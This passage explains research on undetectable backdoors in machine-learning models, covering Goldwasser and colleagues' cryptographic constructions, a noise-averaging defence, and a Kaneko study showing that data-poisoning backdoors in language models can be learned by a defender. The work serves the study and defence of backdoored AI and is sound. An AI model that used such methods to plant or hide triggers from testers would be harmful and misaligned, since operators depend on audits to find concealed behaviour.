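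The guarantee applies to a tester who can only send inputs and observe outputs. Someone who reads the model's code might notice the signature check, even if they could not trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who has the complete network and its training data, but only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. The attacker runs the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. For one kind, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For the other, it assumes that sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many variables, is hard.

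Goldwasser and colleagues call this stronger result a proof of concept. Practical networks usually start from random weights, which training then adjusts. It is still unknown whether a backdoor in the random numbers would survive training, so their strongest guarantee does not extend to today's language models.

The paper also describes a defence that doesn't require finding the backdoor. The operator adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers, which cancels the effect of very small changes. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, and more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change.

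These proofs concern searching for a backdoor before anyone uses it. Christiano expected it to be easier to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) summarises later work on this second task by Christiano and three colleagues. They showed that a defender can efficiently flag triggered inputs if the attacker must choose the model from a class of functions that is efficient to learn. They also showed that no efficient defence is possible in general for a much broader class, under an assumption about how well an attacker can scramble a program to hide its workings.

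Kaneko's result limits what an attacker can do by poisoning training data. If the model receives the trigger rule only through the labels on poisoned examples, it has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

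Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, the trigger was a number of at least 512 at a secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and checked the remainder after dividing by 1,024. Both sides' models performed at chance on new lists, although the attacker's had memorised many of the training examples.

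Most of the backdoors used to test language-model detectors come from training data, so they probably lack this kind of cryptographic protection. An attacker who can edit the weights directly does not face the limit. Kaneko's result also concerns working out a trigger rule from labelled examples, not discovering that a backdoor exists, and an operator whose alarm has never gone off may have no triggered examples.
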